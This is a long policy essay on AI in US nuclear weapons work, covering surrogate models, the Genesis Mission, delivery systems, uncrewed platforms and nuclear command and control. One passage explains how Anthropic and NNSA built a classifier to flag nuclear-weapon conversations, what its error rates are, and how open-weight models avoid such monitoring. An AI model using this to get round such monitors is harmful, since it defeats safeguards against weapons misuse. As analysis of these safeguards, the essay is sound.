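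Venado then moved to a classified network. In January 2025 Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) had announced a partnership with OpenAI to install the company's reasoning models on the machine, and by that August Venado was running o3, then OpenAI's latest. Researchers at all three weapons laboratories share the machine. Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) lists plutonium ageing among its classified subjects, and Teresa Robbins, then NNSA's acting head, said the agency was using AI to analyse diagnostic data, improve the design of experiments and run its facilities better. In *Strengthening America’s AI leadership with the US national laboratories*, OpenAI promises "careful and selective review of use cases" in nuclear security, and advice from its researchers with security clearances.

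In its 2026 notice marking a year of the partnership, Los Alamos National Laboratory reports increased use of the models on Venado. More use suggests that scientists find them helpful, but it does not show that assessments have become more accurate. A journalist who visited in January 2026 for Vox's *What happened when they installed ChatGPT on a nuclear supercomputer* (2026) found the staff relaxed about the larger dangers of AI. Alex Scheinker, a physicist who uses AI to run the laboratory's particle accelerator, called it "just more math". That attitude is reasonable for an accelerator, because its operators find out fairly quickly whether a setting was good. Plutonium ages over decades, so a mistaken prediction about its ageing could go unnoticed for much longer.

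### What the Genesis Mission adds

President Trump signed the executive order for the Genesis Mission on 24 November 2025, according to the Department of Energy's *The Genesis Mission Has Launched!* (2026). The order directs the Department's 17 national laboratories, including the three that design weapons, towards AI-assisted research. The American Nuclear Society's *DOE publishes 26 Genesis Mission AI challenges for energy and national security* (2026) reports that the Department published 26 research challenges in February 2026. Seven of them focus on nuclear weapons and national security, according to Scientific American's *Trump’s Genesis Mission puts AI to work on nuclear weapons*.

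One of the seven challenges is about old records. The Department of Energy's *Genesis Mission National Science and Technology Challenges* describes more than eight decades of classified experiments, weapon tests and other nuclear research, much of it surviving only as handwritten notes, printed paper or photographs. The department wants AI to read these records, extract the data, reconstruct the objects in drawings and link everything to the historical test results. Herbert Lin told Scientific American that the archive "no doubt" held interesting material that the laboratories had not found. This could matter more for certification than a faster computer, since old tests are the only direct evidence of how a complete warhead performs.

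Another project would have AI agents schedule experiments at crowded facilities and steer them while they run, with human approval at set points. A third would connect the laboratories that design warheads to the plants that make them through a shared digital model, and would create an "AI-integrated Certification Environment". Scientific American rates this last project as more dangerous than the others because it aims to advance weapons faster.

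In a later, expanded edition of its list, the Department of Energy now wants AI agents to automate or streamline the design, simulation, testing and certification of conventional and nuclear weapon components, and expects development time to fall "from years to months". For production, it wants sensors that detect anomalies while a material is being made, so that the process can be corrected at once. It also expects AI to invent and test ways of purifying plutonium in days instead of months. These figures are goals, and the entries on weapon design and materials set no targets for accuracy.

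So far, public money has tended to go to energy. Horwath (2026), in *Los Alamos, Sandia to work on AI projects for Trump's Genesis Mission*, reports that the two laboratories will lead 13 projects on subjects such as fusion, nuclear fuel and critical minerals, within a programme that has grown to $5 billion. Classified weapons work may not appear in such a list. Congress did give NNSA $115 million in 2025 specifically for AI in nuclear security missions, about an eighth of what the agency requested for advanced simulation and computing in 2027. NNSA (2026) has also announced two more supercomputers for Los Alamos, Mission and Vision.

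### How a wrong answer could pass

A surrogate produces an output for any input, including inputs far from its training examples. As a warhead ages, it slowly drifts from the conditions that scientists simulated when it was new. Each refurbishment adds small changes, and NNSA warned Congress in 2007 that these could accumulate until a warhead was well removed from the tested design. Unless the surrogate also estimates its own reliability, its output does not show whether it is extrapolating beyond its training examples.

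Scientists can catch many of a surrogate's errors by running the full simulation at the doubtful point and comparing the results. But agreement shows only that the surrogate copies the simulation well, and the simulation may itself be wrong. The simulation is much harder to check than the surrogate, because its developers adjusted it to fit nuclear tests from 1992 and earlier, and new experiments are non-nuclear and test only parts of the physics.

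Running a surrogate many times can hide its error. If it reads 12 units too high, as in the third row of the table, the average of ten thousand results will be very steady but still 12 units too high. An official who sees the narrow spread could mistake it for a small U. Sound practice is to count the surrogate's error as a separate part of U, measure it on full simulations that were kept out of the training data, and enlarge it for cases near the edge of that data.

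Archive work carries a subtler risk. A program might misread a figure in a 1960s notebook, or fill in part of a drawing with a plausible guess, and a physicist might later use the result to adjust a simulation. The error would then be part of the evidence that everyone uses to check the models. The Department plans quality checks and a record of where each item came from. These would help a physicist trace a figure back to the notebook, but only if the physicist had a reason to doubt it.

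The most serious objection is to the Department's hope of running fewer physical tests. Its first list includes cutting the number of costly physical tests, and the later one includes significantly reducing "the need for extensive qualification testing". Some of those tests surely are redundant, and a model that identifies them would free scarce facilities for better experiments. But engineers also use physical tests to discover that a model is wrong. If NNSA drops a test because the model predicts its result with high confidence, and the prediction is wrong, the error goes undetected. A safer rule would keep some tests chosen at random, including ones whose results everyone thinks they know.

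The Department promises to keep "weapon professionals responsible for high-consequence technical judgment". This is the right principle, but it depends on those professionals being able to disagree with the software. Designers with experience of nuclear tests could compare calculations with what they had seen in the tests. Their successors will learn mainly from simulations and, increasingly, from AI summaries of them, so automation bias could grow as the older generation leaves.

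### New warheads and renewed testing

In 2025 NNSA set up a Nuclear Deterrence Rapid Capabilities Team. Williams says the team intends to demonstrate new weapon systems within two years and deliver a usable version within two more. By comparison, even the modest W88 alteration took nine years to reach its first finished unit. NNSA hopes AI will help it work faster, and Williams expects the Genesis Mission to speed the discovery and manufacture of new materials and weapon designs.

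Production also takes time. Williams told Congress that the production system lacks the capability and the capacity for its expanded mission. Los Alamos aims to make at least 100 plutonium pits, the cores of warheads, by the end of 2028. NNSA's goal across two sites is 80 a year as close to 2030 as possible. A new uranium plant in Tennessee will cost $10.35 billion under its current baseline. Even if a laboratory finished a design in six months, it would still have to wait for such facilities. AI that improves casting or purification would probably affect how many warheads the United States can build more than AI that draws up designs would.

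If AI makes officials confident enough to accept warhead designs further from tested ones, limits on nuclear testing will restrain new warheads less, without any country breaking a treaty or setting off a detectable explosion. Foreign governments would have to guess whether that confidence was justified. An adversary that believed American claims about faster design might accelerate its own programme even if the claims were exaggerated.

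AI could strengthen the case for or against nuclear testing. Better analysis of existing warheads gives the laboratory directors firmer grounds for telling the Secretary of Energy that tests are unnecessary. A new design that differs greatly from those already tested gives sceptics a reason to demand a test. The discovery that a widely used surrogate had been wrong for years might do the same, because it would cast doubt on assessments that relied on it. A false alarm about ageing could also give sceptics a reason to demand a test if officials acted on it before anyone examined the part.

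According to the Congressional Research Service's *National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) FY2027 Budget and Policy Issues* (2026), the Senate Armed Services Committee asked NNSA for one briefing on AI in weapons design and stewardship and another on readiness for nuclear explosive tests. The committee's bill would also authorise up to two new or modified nuclear weapons. Exchange Monitor's *Morning Briefing* (2026) noted that the administration's April 2026 budget request had no line for nuclear testing. The funding for subcritical experiments suggests that NNSA still expects to obtain new evidence mainly without nuclear explosions.

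### Leakage of weapons knowledge

AI can make weapons knowledge easier to steal from the enterprise, or help outsiders assemble it. The archive project increases the first danger. Paper records in a locked vault are hard to search, even for a thief who gets in. A central, searchable collection removes that obstacle, and a model trained on it might reveal parts of it in answer to the right questions. Running the OpenAI models on a classified network reduces the exposure to outsiders but does little against an insider with access. For this reason, Bahrad Sokhansanj of the Institute for Law and AI, a former Livermore employee, suggests to Scientific American that the Department spend some Genesis resources on cybersecurity.

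The second danger concerns public chatbots. Anthropic, which makes the Claude chatbot, began working with NNSA in April 2024 to find out whether its models could help someone develop a nuclear weapon. NNSA staff spent a year probing the models in a secure environment. They then gave the company a list of warning signs, written so that it could be used outside classified settings, and Anthropic turned the list into a classifier, a program that labels conversations as harmful or harmless. Because NNSA could not share its secrets and Anthropic could not share its users' conversations, they tested the classifier on artificial prompts and refined it in several rounds. Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* reported the result on 21 August 2025.

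According to Anthropic's *Nuclear safeguards for AI*, the classifier caught 94.8 per cent of the harmful prompts, wrongly flagged none of the harmless ones and labelled 96.2 per cent of all prompts correctly. These figures are consistent only if nearly three-quarters of the prompts were harmful. FedScoop gives the total as more than 300, so roughly 80 were harmless. Finding no false alarms in 80 prompts is encouraging, but statistically compatible with a true false-alarm rate of almost 4 per cent.

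Harmful conversations are rare in real use, so most of the conversations a classifier flags can be harmless. Suppose one in 100,000 is harmful and the classifier wrongly flags one harmless conversation in 1,000. In a million conversations, it would catch nine or ten harmful ones and flag about 1,000 harmless ones. Anthropic met this problem after deployment, when news from the Middle East led people to discuss nuclear weapons and the classifier flagged some of those conversations. A second step, which summarises several flagged conversations together, showed that these were about current events. The classifier also caught Anthropic's own testers, who did not know it was running.

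The arrangement is a useful example of how a weapons agency can tell companies what to look for without revealing secrets. But it covers only companies that adopt it. Someone who downloads an open-weight model, whose parameters are public, can run it without such a monitor.

### How much risk is that?

Shanahan thinks that AI may often add "clear value with minimal risk", and gives warhead design, weapon safety and security, and scientific discovery as examples. He judges AI mainly by whether it could contribute to a mistaken launch. By that standard he is right, because surrogate models are not used to send orders or report attacks, and months or years separate a calculation at Los Alamos from a warhead on a submarine. But the standard leaves out other risks, such as a warhead type that does not work, competition in new designs, and theft of a searchable archive. Lin's six criteria cover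 some of these risks and give different results for different uses of AI within the layer.

| Criterion | Searching old records | Surrogates for existing warheads | AI-led certification of a novel design |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low stakes | Mostly, apart from leaks | No: an error can affect a whole warhead type | No |
| Commercial analogue | Strong: legal and technical archives | Good: aircraft and engine design | Weak: civilian firms test the complete product |
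| Time for review | Ample | Ample, within a yearly cycle | Ample now; shorter if development takes months |
| Ground truth | The original document | Full simulation, partial experiments, old tests | Simulation and partial experiments; old tests apply less |
| Separability | Yes, if the originals are kept | Yes, while staff can run the full codes | Doubtful once design and certification share one system |
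| Means to contain failure | Good for misreadings, poor for leaks | Good before deployment | Good before deployment, if someone notices |

Surrogates for existing warheads meet the criteria fairly well despite the high stakes, because the laboratories have time, older methods to fall back on and a record of tests on similar devices. Shanahan's judgement holds for these surrogates as long as NNSA keeps the older methods in working order and continues the physical tests. It is much harder to defend for the certification of novel designs. The criteria also omit a risk from novel designs, because they cover only the consequences of AI failure. A system that worked as intended, and let the United States field new warheads every few years, could still set off a competition with Russia and China.

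## Delivery vehicles and the platforms that carry them

Once NNSA has certified and built a warhead, the Navy or the Air Force mounts it on a delivery vehicle, the missile or aircraft that carries it to a target. A platform carries or houses the delivery vehicle, and a launcher is the device that fires it. Most nuclear delivery vehicles are missiles, which have never had anyone aboard. Mobile nuclear platforms have nearly always had crews, but better automation is making it possible to operate them without people aboard.

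### Vehicle, platform and launcher

For a Minuteman III, the missile is the vehicle, and the silo is both launcher and platform. Two officers in an underground control centre several kilometres away watch over ten missiles through buried cables, and nobody works inside the silo. On a submarine, the Trident II missile is the vehicle, the tube is the launcher and the boat is the platform.

Bombers are harder to classify because their role depends on what they carry. A B-2 drops bombs, so the aircraft is the vehicle and its air base is the platform. A B-52H carries nuclear cruise missiles, small uncrewed jets that it releases far from the target. The cruise missile is then the vehicle, the B-52H is the platform, and the rack that holds and releases the missile is the launcher. Lin's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* lists aircraft as vehicles and air bases as platforms, which fits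 the B-2 better than the B-52H. New START's rule for counting bombers avoided this problem.

### Replacing the American force

The United States is replacing or rebuilding almost all of these systems. The dates below are plans, and several have already slipped.

| In service now | Role | Replacement | Planned date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minuteman III | Vehicle (silo missile) | Sentinel | Originally September 2030; at least three years later by the Pentagon's 2024 estimate |
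| Trident II D5 | Vehicle (submarine missile) | A further life-extended version | Around the end of the 2030s |
| Ohio class | Platform (submarine) | Columbia class | First patrol in the early 2030s |
| B-2 | Vehicle (bomber) | B-21 | In flight testing since November 2023 |
| Air-launched cruise missile | Vehicle | Long-Range Standoff missile | Around 2030 |
| B-52H | Platform (bomber) | The same aircraft with new engines | 2030s |
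| None | Vehicle (sea-launched cruise missile) | SLCM-N | Limited deployment by September 2032; initial operational capability by September 2034 |

Congress is pushing some of these programmes harder than the Pentagon has asked. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *What's New for Nukes in the New NDAA?*, the defence act that became law on 18 December 2025 authorised $210 million for SLCM-N, although the Pentagon had requested no discretionary money for it, and brought its first deployment forward by two years. The act also wrote into permanent law a minimum of 400 deployed ICBMs and 450 launch facilities. But the final text dropped a Senate provision that would have set September 2033 as Sentinel's in-service date, and the Federation thinks this may be a sign that Congress expects further delay.

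Each year of delay to Sentinel, the replacement for the Minuteman III, keeps the older missile in service for another year. The Government Accountability Office reported in September 2025 that the Air Force might have to operate some Minuteman IIIs until 2050, about eighty years after the first ones entered service. Maintaining them is the most immediate use AI could have in this layer.

### Predicting which part will fail

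Predictive maintenance relies on sensor readings from each part. For example, sensors on a bomber's fuel pump record its pressure, temperature and vibration on every flight. Engineers label old recordings with what happened next, such as whether the pump failed within 50 flying hours, and train a model on them. Given a new recording, the model estimates the probability that the pump will fail in the next 50 flying hours.

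Someone then has to decide how high that probability must be before a technician removes the pump. Suppose that early replacement wastes $20,000 and a failure in flight costs $200,000. Replacing the pump pays when

probability of failure × $200,000 > $20,000

which means a probability above 0.1.

A good model for predicting failures still flags many sound parts. In a hypothetical fleet of 1,000 pumps, 20 are about to fail. The model flags 90 per cent of those and 5 per cent of the other 980, so technicians remove 18 failing pumps and 49 sound ones, and two failing pumps stay in service. An airline would accept this result because it can test the removed pumps on a bench and return the 49 sound ones to stock. The result is worse for a force whose suppliers no longer make the part, especially if removing a pump causes wear.

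The threshold is also harder to set for a nuclear force, because there is no sensible dollar figure for a bomber that fails on the day a president orders it to fly. An officer who puts a very high figure on that failure will lower the threshold and use up spares faster, which may ground more aircraft later. A maintenance office that sets the threshold is therefore also deciding, in a small way, how well the force meets the "always" requirement.

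The US Air Force has the most relevant experience. Lin cites its decision, reported in May 2023, to make an AI-enabled predictive maintenance program its system of record, or official source of such data. But in December 2022 the Government Accountability Office found that the American services had made limited progress with predictive maintenance, even though policy had favoured it for well over a decade. The services were not consistently measuring whether it worked. Airlines' experience makes it reasonable to think the method helps, but nobody has published figures showing how much it improves the readiness of nuclear forces.

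Models that predict failures would probably help bombers more than missiles. Bombers fly often, and their parts fail often enough to give a model examples. A Minuteman III sits in a silo for years and flies once at most. Its guidance unit runs continuously and produces data, but its solid rocket motors do nothing until ignited. The Air Force learns about the motors by cutting some open and by launching a few missiles a year without warheads. Militarnyi's *USA To Test Minuteman III Missile During Trump, Putin, and Xi Jinping* (2026) reported that the Air Force had scheduled one such launch for 18 November, during the Shenzhen summit. A few flights a year might reveal a fault that most of the missiles share, but they are far too few to train a model to predict which missile will fail next.

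### Finding the way in flight

A ballistic missile leaves little room for AI. Its engines burn for a few minutes while an inertial system, which calculates the missile's position from measured accelerations, steers it onto the right path. After that, the warheads mostly fall along a course determined by physics.

A cruise missile flies low for up to a few hours, and inertial errors grow with time, so it needs corrections along the way. The older method is terrain matching. Before launch, planners load height maps of selected areas along the route. Over each area, the missile's altimeter measures the ground beneath it, and the computer looks for the strip of map that fits best. Suppose the measured heights are 112, 130, 151 and 124 metres:

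| Strip of stored map | Heights (m) | Average difference from measurement (m) |
|---|---|---|
| A | 110, 131, 149, 125 | 1.5 |
| B | 126, 118, 140, 139 | 13 |

The missile is over strip A, so the computer corrects its position estimate to match. Real systems compare longer profiles with many more strips, but the arithmetic is just as simple. If no strip fits within a set limit, the computer can reject the correction and continue with inertial guidance. Engineers know in advance that terrain matching works badly over flat ground and not at all over open water.

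Learned perception replaces the height profile with a camera or radar image and a neural network trained to recognise places or objects. Such a network can cope with changes of season, light and viewing angle that would confuse simple image matching, and it does not need a satellite signal, which an enemy could jam. Drones in Ukraine already use image recognition to stay on a target after jamming has cut the radio link. These drones are cheap, however, so operators can fly thousands and use the failures to improve the software.

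Engineers could test a nuclear cruise missile's neural network in ordinary flights, but during a nuclear war it might have to work over burning cities, smoke and flattened landmarks, and there are no training images of those conditions. A terrain-matching computer usually registers a poor match as a large error, while a neural network can give a wrong answer with high confidence. For a fixed target with known coordinates, the improvement is probably too small to justify the extra uncertainty, unless the network serves only as a backup that terrain matching can override.

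AI can also help before launch. Lin mentions using it to plan the best flight path for a cruise missile ahead of a conflict, when staff have time to examine the route. This belongs mostly to attack planning and is less risky than changing the route in flight.

Letting a missile search an area for a mobile target, such as a missile launcher, would be a larger step than letting it navigate to a place that a person chose, because the missile would have to judge whether a lorry in its camera image is a launcher. The hardware may be identical for both tasks, so a foreign inspector examining the missile could not tell whether its software was able to search for targets.

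### Poseidon and Burevestnik

Russia is developing two nuclear-powered weapons that could travel for much longer than the half-hour a ballistic missile takes. One is Poseidon, a giant torpedo designed to retaliate against coastal targets after a first exchange of warheads. Nilsen (2026), in *Russia's doomsday submarine sets sail for the first time*, gives its reported range as 10,000 kilometres and its maximum depth as 1,000 metres.

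In October 2025 President Putin said that a submarine had launched a Poseidon and that its reactor had run "for a certain period of time", which falls well short of a full-range voyage. The navy originally expected the *Khabarovsk*, the first of three submarines intended to carry Poseidon, in 2020. It put to sea on 17 August 2026, according to Russian military blogs that Nilsen cites. According to Lenta.ru, the analyst Dmitry Kornev told the newspaper Izvestia in October 2026 that full trials of the weapon would run from another submarine, the *Belgorod*. Experts quoted in the same coverage, relayed by the Chinese site ifeng, expect the first Poseidons on duty before 2030, but they are outsiders guessing about a programme with a record of delay.

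While Poseidon is aboard the *Khabarovsk*, it fits the definitions, with the torpedo as the vehicle and the submarine as the platform. Another analyst in the ifeng account, Dmitry Boltenkov, describes a Poseidon that waits motionless somewhere in the ocean and starts when it receives a signal. It would then be vehicle, launcher and platform, with no crew nearby. Boltenkov also thinks it could attack groups of ships. Unlike a harbour, ships can travel more than a thousand kilometres while the torpedo is on its way, so the weapon would need either new instructions or software able to find and choose targets. Nothing published shows that Russia has built such software.

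Burevestnik is a cruise missile powered by a nuclear reactor. When Putin announced a successful test in October 2023, many Western experts were sceptical (Associated Press, *Russia tested nuclear-powered missile with global range, Putin says*, 2023). Two years later, Russia's top general reported a flight of 14,000 kilometres lasting about 15 hours. In August 2026, both aircraft that Russia uses to track missile tests arrived on the Arctic archipelago of Novaya Zemlya. The Insider's *Russia is preparing another test of its “flying Chornobyl” Burevestnik cruise missile* (2026) took this as a sign of a coming launch, and the Barents Observer reported ships in the area as well. These preparations do not establish that a test took place or succeeded.

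Burevestnik is a delivery vehicle like any other cruise missile, but it flies for much longer, so its navigation errors have more time to build up. If, for illustration, an inertial system drifted by one kilometre for every hour without a correction, Burevestnik would be 15 kilometres off course after 15 hours. At its reported top speed of 110 to 130 kilometres an hour, Poseidon would take 77 to 91 hours to cover its full range, and the same drift would put it some 80 or 90 kilometres from its target. Good submarine systems drift far less, but both weapons clearly need some way to correct their course across oceans that offer few landmarks.

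### The B-21 and what a person can still stop

The American B-21 bomber raises the problem in a milder form. Its designers allowed for flight without a crew, but when the Air Force unveiled the aircraft in December 2022, it said that nobody had decided to use that option. The Pentagon does not seem to be in a hurry either. Scharre and Depp (2026), in *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI*, judge that bringing AI into nuclear operations is "clearly taking a back seat" to its use in planning, intelligence analysis and office work.

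An uncrewed B-21 would be easier to stop than a ballistic missile, which nobody can call back. Missiles on test flights carry equipment that lets a safety officer destroy them if they stray. Operational missiles do not carry this equipment, partly because an enemy who learned the codes could use it too.

| System | Time from launch or take-off | What a person can still stop |
|---|---|---|
| Minuteman III or Trident II | About 30 minutes or less | Nothing |
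| Cruise missile from a B-52H | Hours on the bomber, then up to a few hours alone | The bomber crew can turn back before release; no published means afterwards |
| B-21 with a crew | Hours | The attack, until the crew releases a weapon |
| B-21 without a crew | Hours | The attack, while the radio link works |
| Burevestnik | About 15 hours in the reported flight | Unknown |
| Poseidon | Three to four days at top speed | Unknown; ordinary radio does not reach its operating depth |

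Time to reconsider a launch is useful only if leaders can still communicate with the weapon. Poseidon would give them days to discover a false alarm or agree a ceasefire, but to receive a recall message it would have to rise towards the surface at intervals or trail an antenna. If it did neither, it could destroy a port after the governments had made peace. A ballistic missile cannot be recalled either, but it lands before anyone can negotiate.

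### What American policy requires

The Department of Defense's rules on autonomous weapons are in Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*. The edition that took effect in January 2023 replaced the 2012 original. It covers armed platforms with people aboard as well as remotely operated ones. Its best-known requirement is that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, which does not require a person to approve each shot.

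The Congressional Research Service (2026) notes that international forums have no agreed definition of a lethal autonomous weapon. The directive defines the terms for American purposes. Once activated, an autonomous weapon system can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. A semi-autonomous one engages only targets that an operator has selected. Senior officials must generally review an autonomous weapon before development and again before it enters service.

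These definitions depend on who chooses the target and have little to do with whether there is a crew, so the directive does not address concerns about uncrewed nuclear platforms as such. A Minuteman III is not an autonomous weapon under the directive, because people chose its target. Neither is an uncrewed B-21 that can attack only coordinates a person has entered, even if it carries nuclear bombs. A Poseidon aimed at a harbour would not be an autonomous weapon either, but one sent to hunt for ships would be.

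The wording is also due to change. On 5 June 2026 a presidential memorandum, NSPM-11, ordered an update within 90 days, by 3 September, and a review every year after that. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, argues for treating the whole software chain that leads to a strike as a weapon system in its own right. In July, Just Security called for the more modest step of tightening definitions, because people routinely use "semi-autonomous", "operator-supervised" and "autonomous" interchangeably. For nuclear forces, even that step would help if it included a separate rule for uncrewed platforms.

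No published American rule appears to require a crew aboard a nuclear bomber. The closest is a promise in the 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, which Lin quotes, to keep a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to "informing and executing" a president's decision on nuclear use. "Executing" must mean something narrower than the whole flight to the target, such as launching or releasing the weapon, because otherwise every ballistic missile would break the promise. An officer on the ground who released an uncrewed bomber's weapons by radio could therefore satisfy it. General Robin Rand, then in charge of the Air Force's bombers and land-based missiles, told Congress in 2016 that he wanted people aboard, particularly for nuclear missions, but his successors may prefer otherwise.

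### Are uncrewed nuclear platforms uniquely dangerous?

Critics of uncrewed nuclear platforms worry most about a lost radio link. Designers must decide in advance what the aircraft does when contact fails. Turning home would let an enemy defeat it by jamming, which undermines the "always" requirement, while continuing to the target would leave nobody able to cancel a mistaken attack, which undermines "never". Circling until contact returns only postpones the choice until the fuel runs low. A crew faces the same dilemma but can weigh what it sees and hears, whereas the software follows a rule written years earlier.

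The warhead's stronglinks make this worse, because a person has to enter the pattern that unlocks them. On a bomber without a crew, the pattern would have to be sent by radio or stored in the aircraft's computer. Sending it would make the weapon depend on the radio link when losing that link would matter most, and storing it aboard would undermine the pattern's purpose.

A country could also lose a nuclear-armed drone. In December 2011 Iran displayed a nearly intact American stealth drone. Iranian officials said they had taken control of it, while American officials blamed a malfunction. Either explanation would be alarming if the drone had carried a nuclear bomb. A navigation error could take an armed drone into foreign airspace, whereas the crew of a piloted aircraft might recognise a coastline and turn round.

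An uncrewed platform also has no one aboard who can refuse an order. In October 1962, while American ships were dropping signalling charges on the Soviet submarine B-59, an officer, Vasily Arkhipov, reportedly talked its captain out of firing a nuclear torpedo. Accounts of the episode differ, but a crew adds people who can doubt an order or a reading of the situation. A government that fears disobedience more than error may therefore see the absence of a crew as an advantage.

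The standard reply is that a human would still give the launch order. No serious proposal would let software start a nuclear war, and the missiles already in service carry out their orders with no one aboard. Human crews have also failed. In August 2007, a B-52 flew from North Dakota to Louisiana with six nuclear-armed cruise missiles that its crew believed had no live warheads, and the Air Force took about a day and a half to notice the mistake.

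That reply shows that uncrewed vehicles are not new, but it does little to justify uncrewed platforms. A missile flies without a crew only after someone has decided to launch it, whereas an armed uncrewed bomber on patrol or on alert would have nobody aboard for hours before any such decision, and most of the accidents described above could happen in those hours. A Minuteman silo has no crew inside either, but it stays behind a fence on home territory, connected by cable to two officers. The unusual danger arises when an uncrewed platform moves, depends on a radio link, and carries a live weapon before anyone has ordered an attack. Flying bombers without crews only when they carry conventional weapons would avoid this danger with little military disadvantage.

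Lin's criteria separate the three uses of AI clearly.

| Criterion | Predictive maintenance | Learned perception in a cruise missile | Uncrewed nuclear platform |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low stakes | Mostly, unless many missiles share a fault | No | No |
| Commercial analogue | Strong: airlines | Partial: delivery drones and driverless cars | Weak: nobody jams or hunts a cargo drone |
| Time for review | Days | Ample in testing, none in flight | Some, while the link works |
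| Ground truth | Good for pumps, poor for rocket motors | Good in trials, none over a devastated landscape | Good for navigation, poor for conduct in a crisis |
| Separability | Yes: return to a fixed schedule | Yes, if terrain matching stays aboard | Yes for the B-21, no for Poseidon |
| Means to contain failure | Good | Poor after launch | Only through the link |

Design choices matter most in determining whether a delivery system can work without its AI. A cruise missile that keeps its terrain-matching computer can discard a neural network's output when it is doubtful, so removing the older equipment to save weight would be a mistake. The B-21 has a cockpit, so the Air Force can fall back on a human crew, an option Russia does not have with the uncrewed Poseidon torpedo. The Air Force will keep that option only as long as it keeps training enough crews for the nuclear mission.

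## Nuclear command and control (NC2) as authority and decision

Nuclear command and control (NC2) is the exercise of authority to give orders to nuclear forces, such as bomber and missile crews. In American doctrine, that authority starts with the President and runs "through established command lines". The Department of Defense requires NC2 to be assured, timely, secure, survivable and enduring, so that a president can still make and communicate decisions at any stage of a crisis.

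### Five functions claimed for both layers

American doctrine divides this work into five functions, which Shanahan places under NC2. The Institute for Security and Technology, a research group, and the Department of Defense place them under NC3. Both placements make sense because each function requires a person with the authority to make a judgement and the equipment that person needs to make it.

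| Function | Shanahan's description, shortened | The judgement (NC2) | The means (NC3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Force management | Assigning, training, deploying and maintaining forces | Which units go on alert | Readiness records, supply systems |
| Planning | Developing and changing plans for nuclear use | Which targets and limits to approve | Target databases, planning software |
| Situation monitoring | Collecting and assessing information on forces, targets and world events | What the reports mean | Satellites, radars, data links |
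| Decision-making | Assessment, review and consultation about nuclear use | Whether to use nuclear weapons | Conference lines, briefing material |
| Force direction | Carrying out decisions to launch, stop, destroy or disable | The order itself, or its cancellation | Transmitters, relay aircraft |

AI enters the last column much more easily than the third. Software that sorts radar tracks is equipment. If it also labels an attack "confirmed" and nobody re-examines the label, it has taken over a judgement that doctrine assigns to a named commander. The boundary between NC2 and NC3 therefore depends on both what the program does and how people use its output.

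### From a warning conference to a launch order

Suppose sensors indicate that missiles are flying towards the United States, and the commander of NORAD, the joint American and Canadian air defence command, judges the warning valid. The Secretary of Defense and the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's most senior military officer, join the President on an emergency conference call.

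According to the Department of Defense, advisers in the conference then brief the President on how likely nuclear weapons are to achieve national objectives, and on the diplomatic, strategic, operational and legal consequences of using them. The President may also consult allies. A military aide who is always near the President carries the prepared options in a briefcase known as the "football". The President can choose one of these options, ask for something else, or wait.

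To give an order, the President reads out a code from a card, and an officer in a command centre checks it. The code proves only who is speaking, so an unwise order, or one based on a false warning, would still pass the check. The command centre then sends a short coded message to the forces, where at least two people compare it with codes they already hold and act together to launch. Land-based missiles can leave their silos within a few minutes of the order.

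An intercontinental missile takes about half an hour to arrive, and one fired from a submarine close to the coast takes much less. Detection, assessment and the briefing leave the President little of that time to decide. Ronald Reagan complained in his memoirs of having six minutes. Shanahan notes that in other cases leaders might have days or weeks to deliberate, and Lin thinks nuclear war is much more likely to grow out of a conventional war than to begin with a surprise attack. A language model that writes assessments would have more influence in a slower decision, because its text would pass through many offices before it reached the President.

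The US president can order a nuclear launch without anyone else's agreement. The rule that two people must act together applies to those who verify and carry out the order, and neither the Secretary of Defense nor Congress has a veto. Officers have a duty to refuse an illegal order, but a launch option that military lawyers reviewed years earlier would probably look legal to a crew with minutes to act. Sole authority makes the decision depend heavily on what the president believes, so the quality of the advice the president receives matters a great deal.

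### When the leader cannot give the order

An enemy might try to kill the leader first. Governments have prepared for this in different ways, and some of their arrangements involve deciding in advance what a living leader would otherwise decide at the time.

The United States relies on a line of succession and on aircraft that can take over from destroyed command centres. Presidents from Eisenhower to Reagan also delegated launch authority to military commanders in some circumstances.

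Each new British prime minister writes a "letter of last resort" to the commander of each missile submarine, to be opened only if the government appears to have been destroyed. The prime minister is said to choose among retaliating, not retaliating, leaving the decision to the commander, and placing the submarine under an ally's command. Officials destroy the letters unread when the prime minister leaves office. The letters preserve a human judgement, but the prime minister makes it without knowing who might attack or why.

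India and Pakistan assign the decision to use nuclear weapons to councils chaired by their prime ministers, at least on paper. A 2022 North Korean law requires a nuclear strike "automatically and immediately" if an attack endangers the country's command system. It is unclear from the law whether "automatically" means launch by a machine or by officers with standing orders.

The Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter, or Dead Hand. Schwartz and Horowitz (2025), in *Out of the Loop*, describe how it worked:

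1. Someone had to turn it on.
2. It then monitored radiation, seismic and air-pressure sensors for a nuclear explosion on Soviet territory.
3. If it detected one, it checked whether a communications link to the leadership was still active.
4. If the link was dead, it transferred launch authority to a lower-level official in a protected bunker.

On this account, the system delegated launch authority automatically but left the launch to a person, which makes it semi-automatic rather than a "doomsday machine". Soviet designers reportedly considered a version without people and rejected it. But most of the evidence comes from retired Soviet officers and engineers. General Sergei Karakaev, the head of Russia's missile forces, confirmed in 2011 that Perimeter existed and was on duty, but Russia has published nothing that shows how the present version works. Outsiders also do not know how much freedom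 the officer in the bunker would have. If the orders are to launch whenever the light turns red, the officer decides very little, despite being in the chain of command.

### Planning an attack in peacetime

American planners already solve problems that suit software. For each target they choose an aim point, which they call the desired ground zero, and they look for points where one weapon would damage several targets. They can also move the aim point away from a city, choose a lower yield, or change the height of the explosion to reduce fallout. A program could search far more combinations than a human team, and staff would have months to check the result.

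How a targeting program ranks aim points depends on what planners tell it to value. Suppose one aim point would destroy two bunkers and kill 40,000 civilians, and another would destroy one bunker and kill 5,000. Software can find both, but to rank them it needs a number for how many additional civilian deaths are acceptable to destroy a second bunker. Choosing that number is an exercise of authority, and a commander who approves the ranked list without seeing it has left part of the decision to whoever chose the number.

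Assumptions about probability matter as well. Planners sometimes assign two weapons to one target, a practice called layering. If each has a damage expectancy of 0.66, as in the hypothetical weapon with a value of 0.9 for each of its four factors, and the two succeed or fail independently, the chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − (1 − 0.66)² ≈ 0.88.

But suppose the reliability factor of 0.9 represents a 10 per cent chance of a fault that all missiles of that type share. Without that factor, each weapon has a 0.9³ = 0.73 chance of success, and the combined figure falls to

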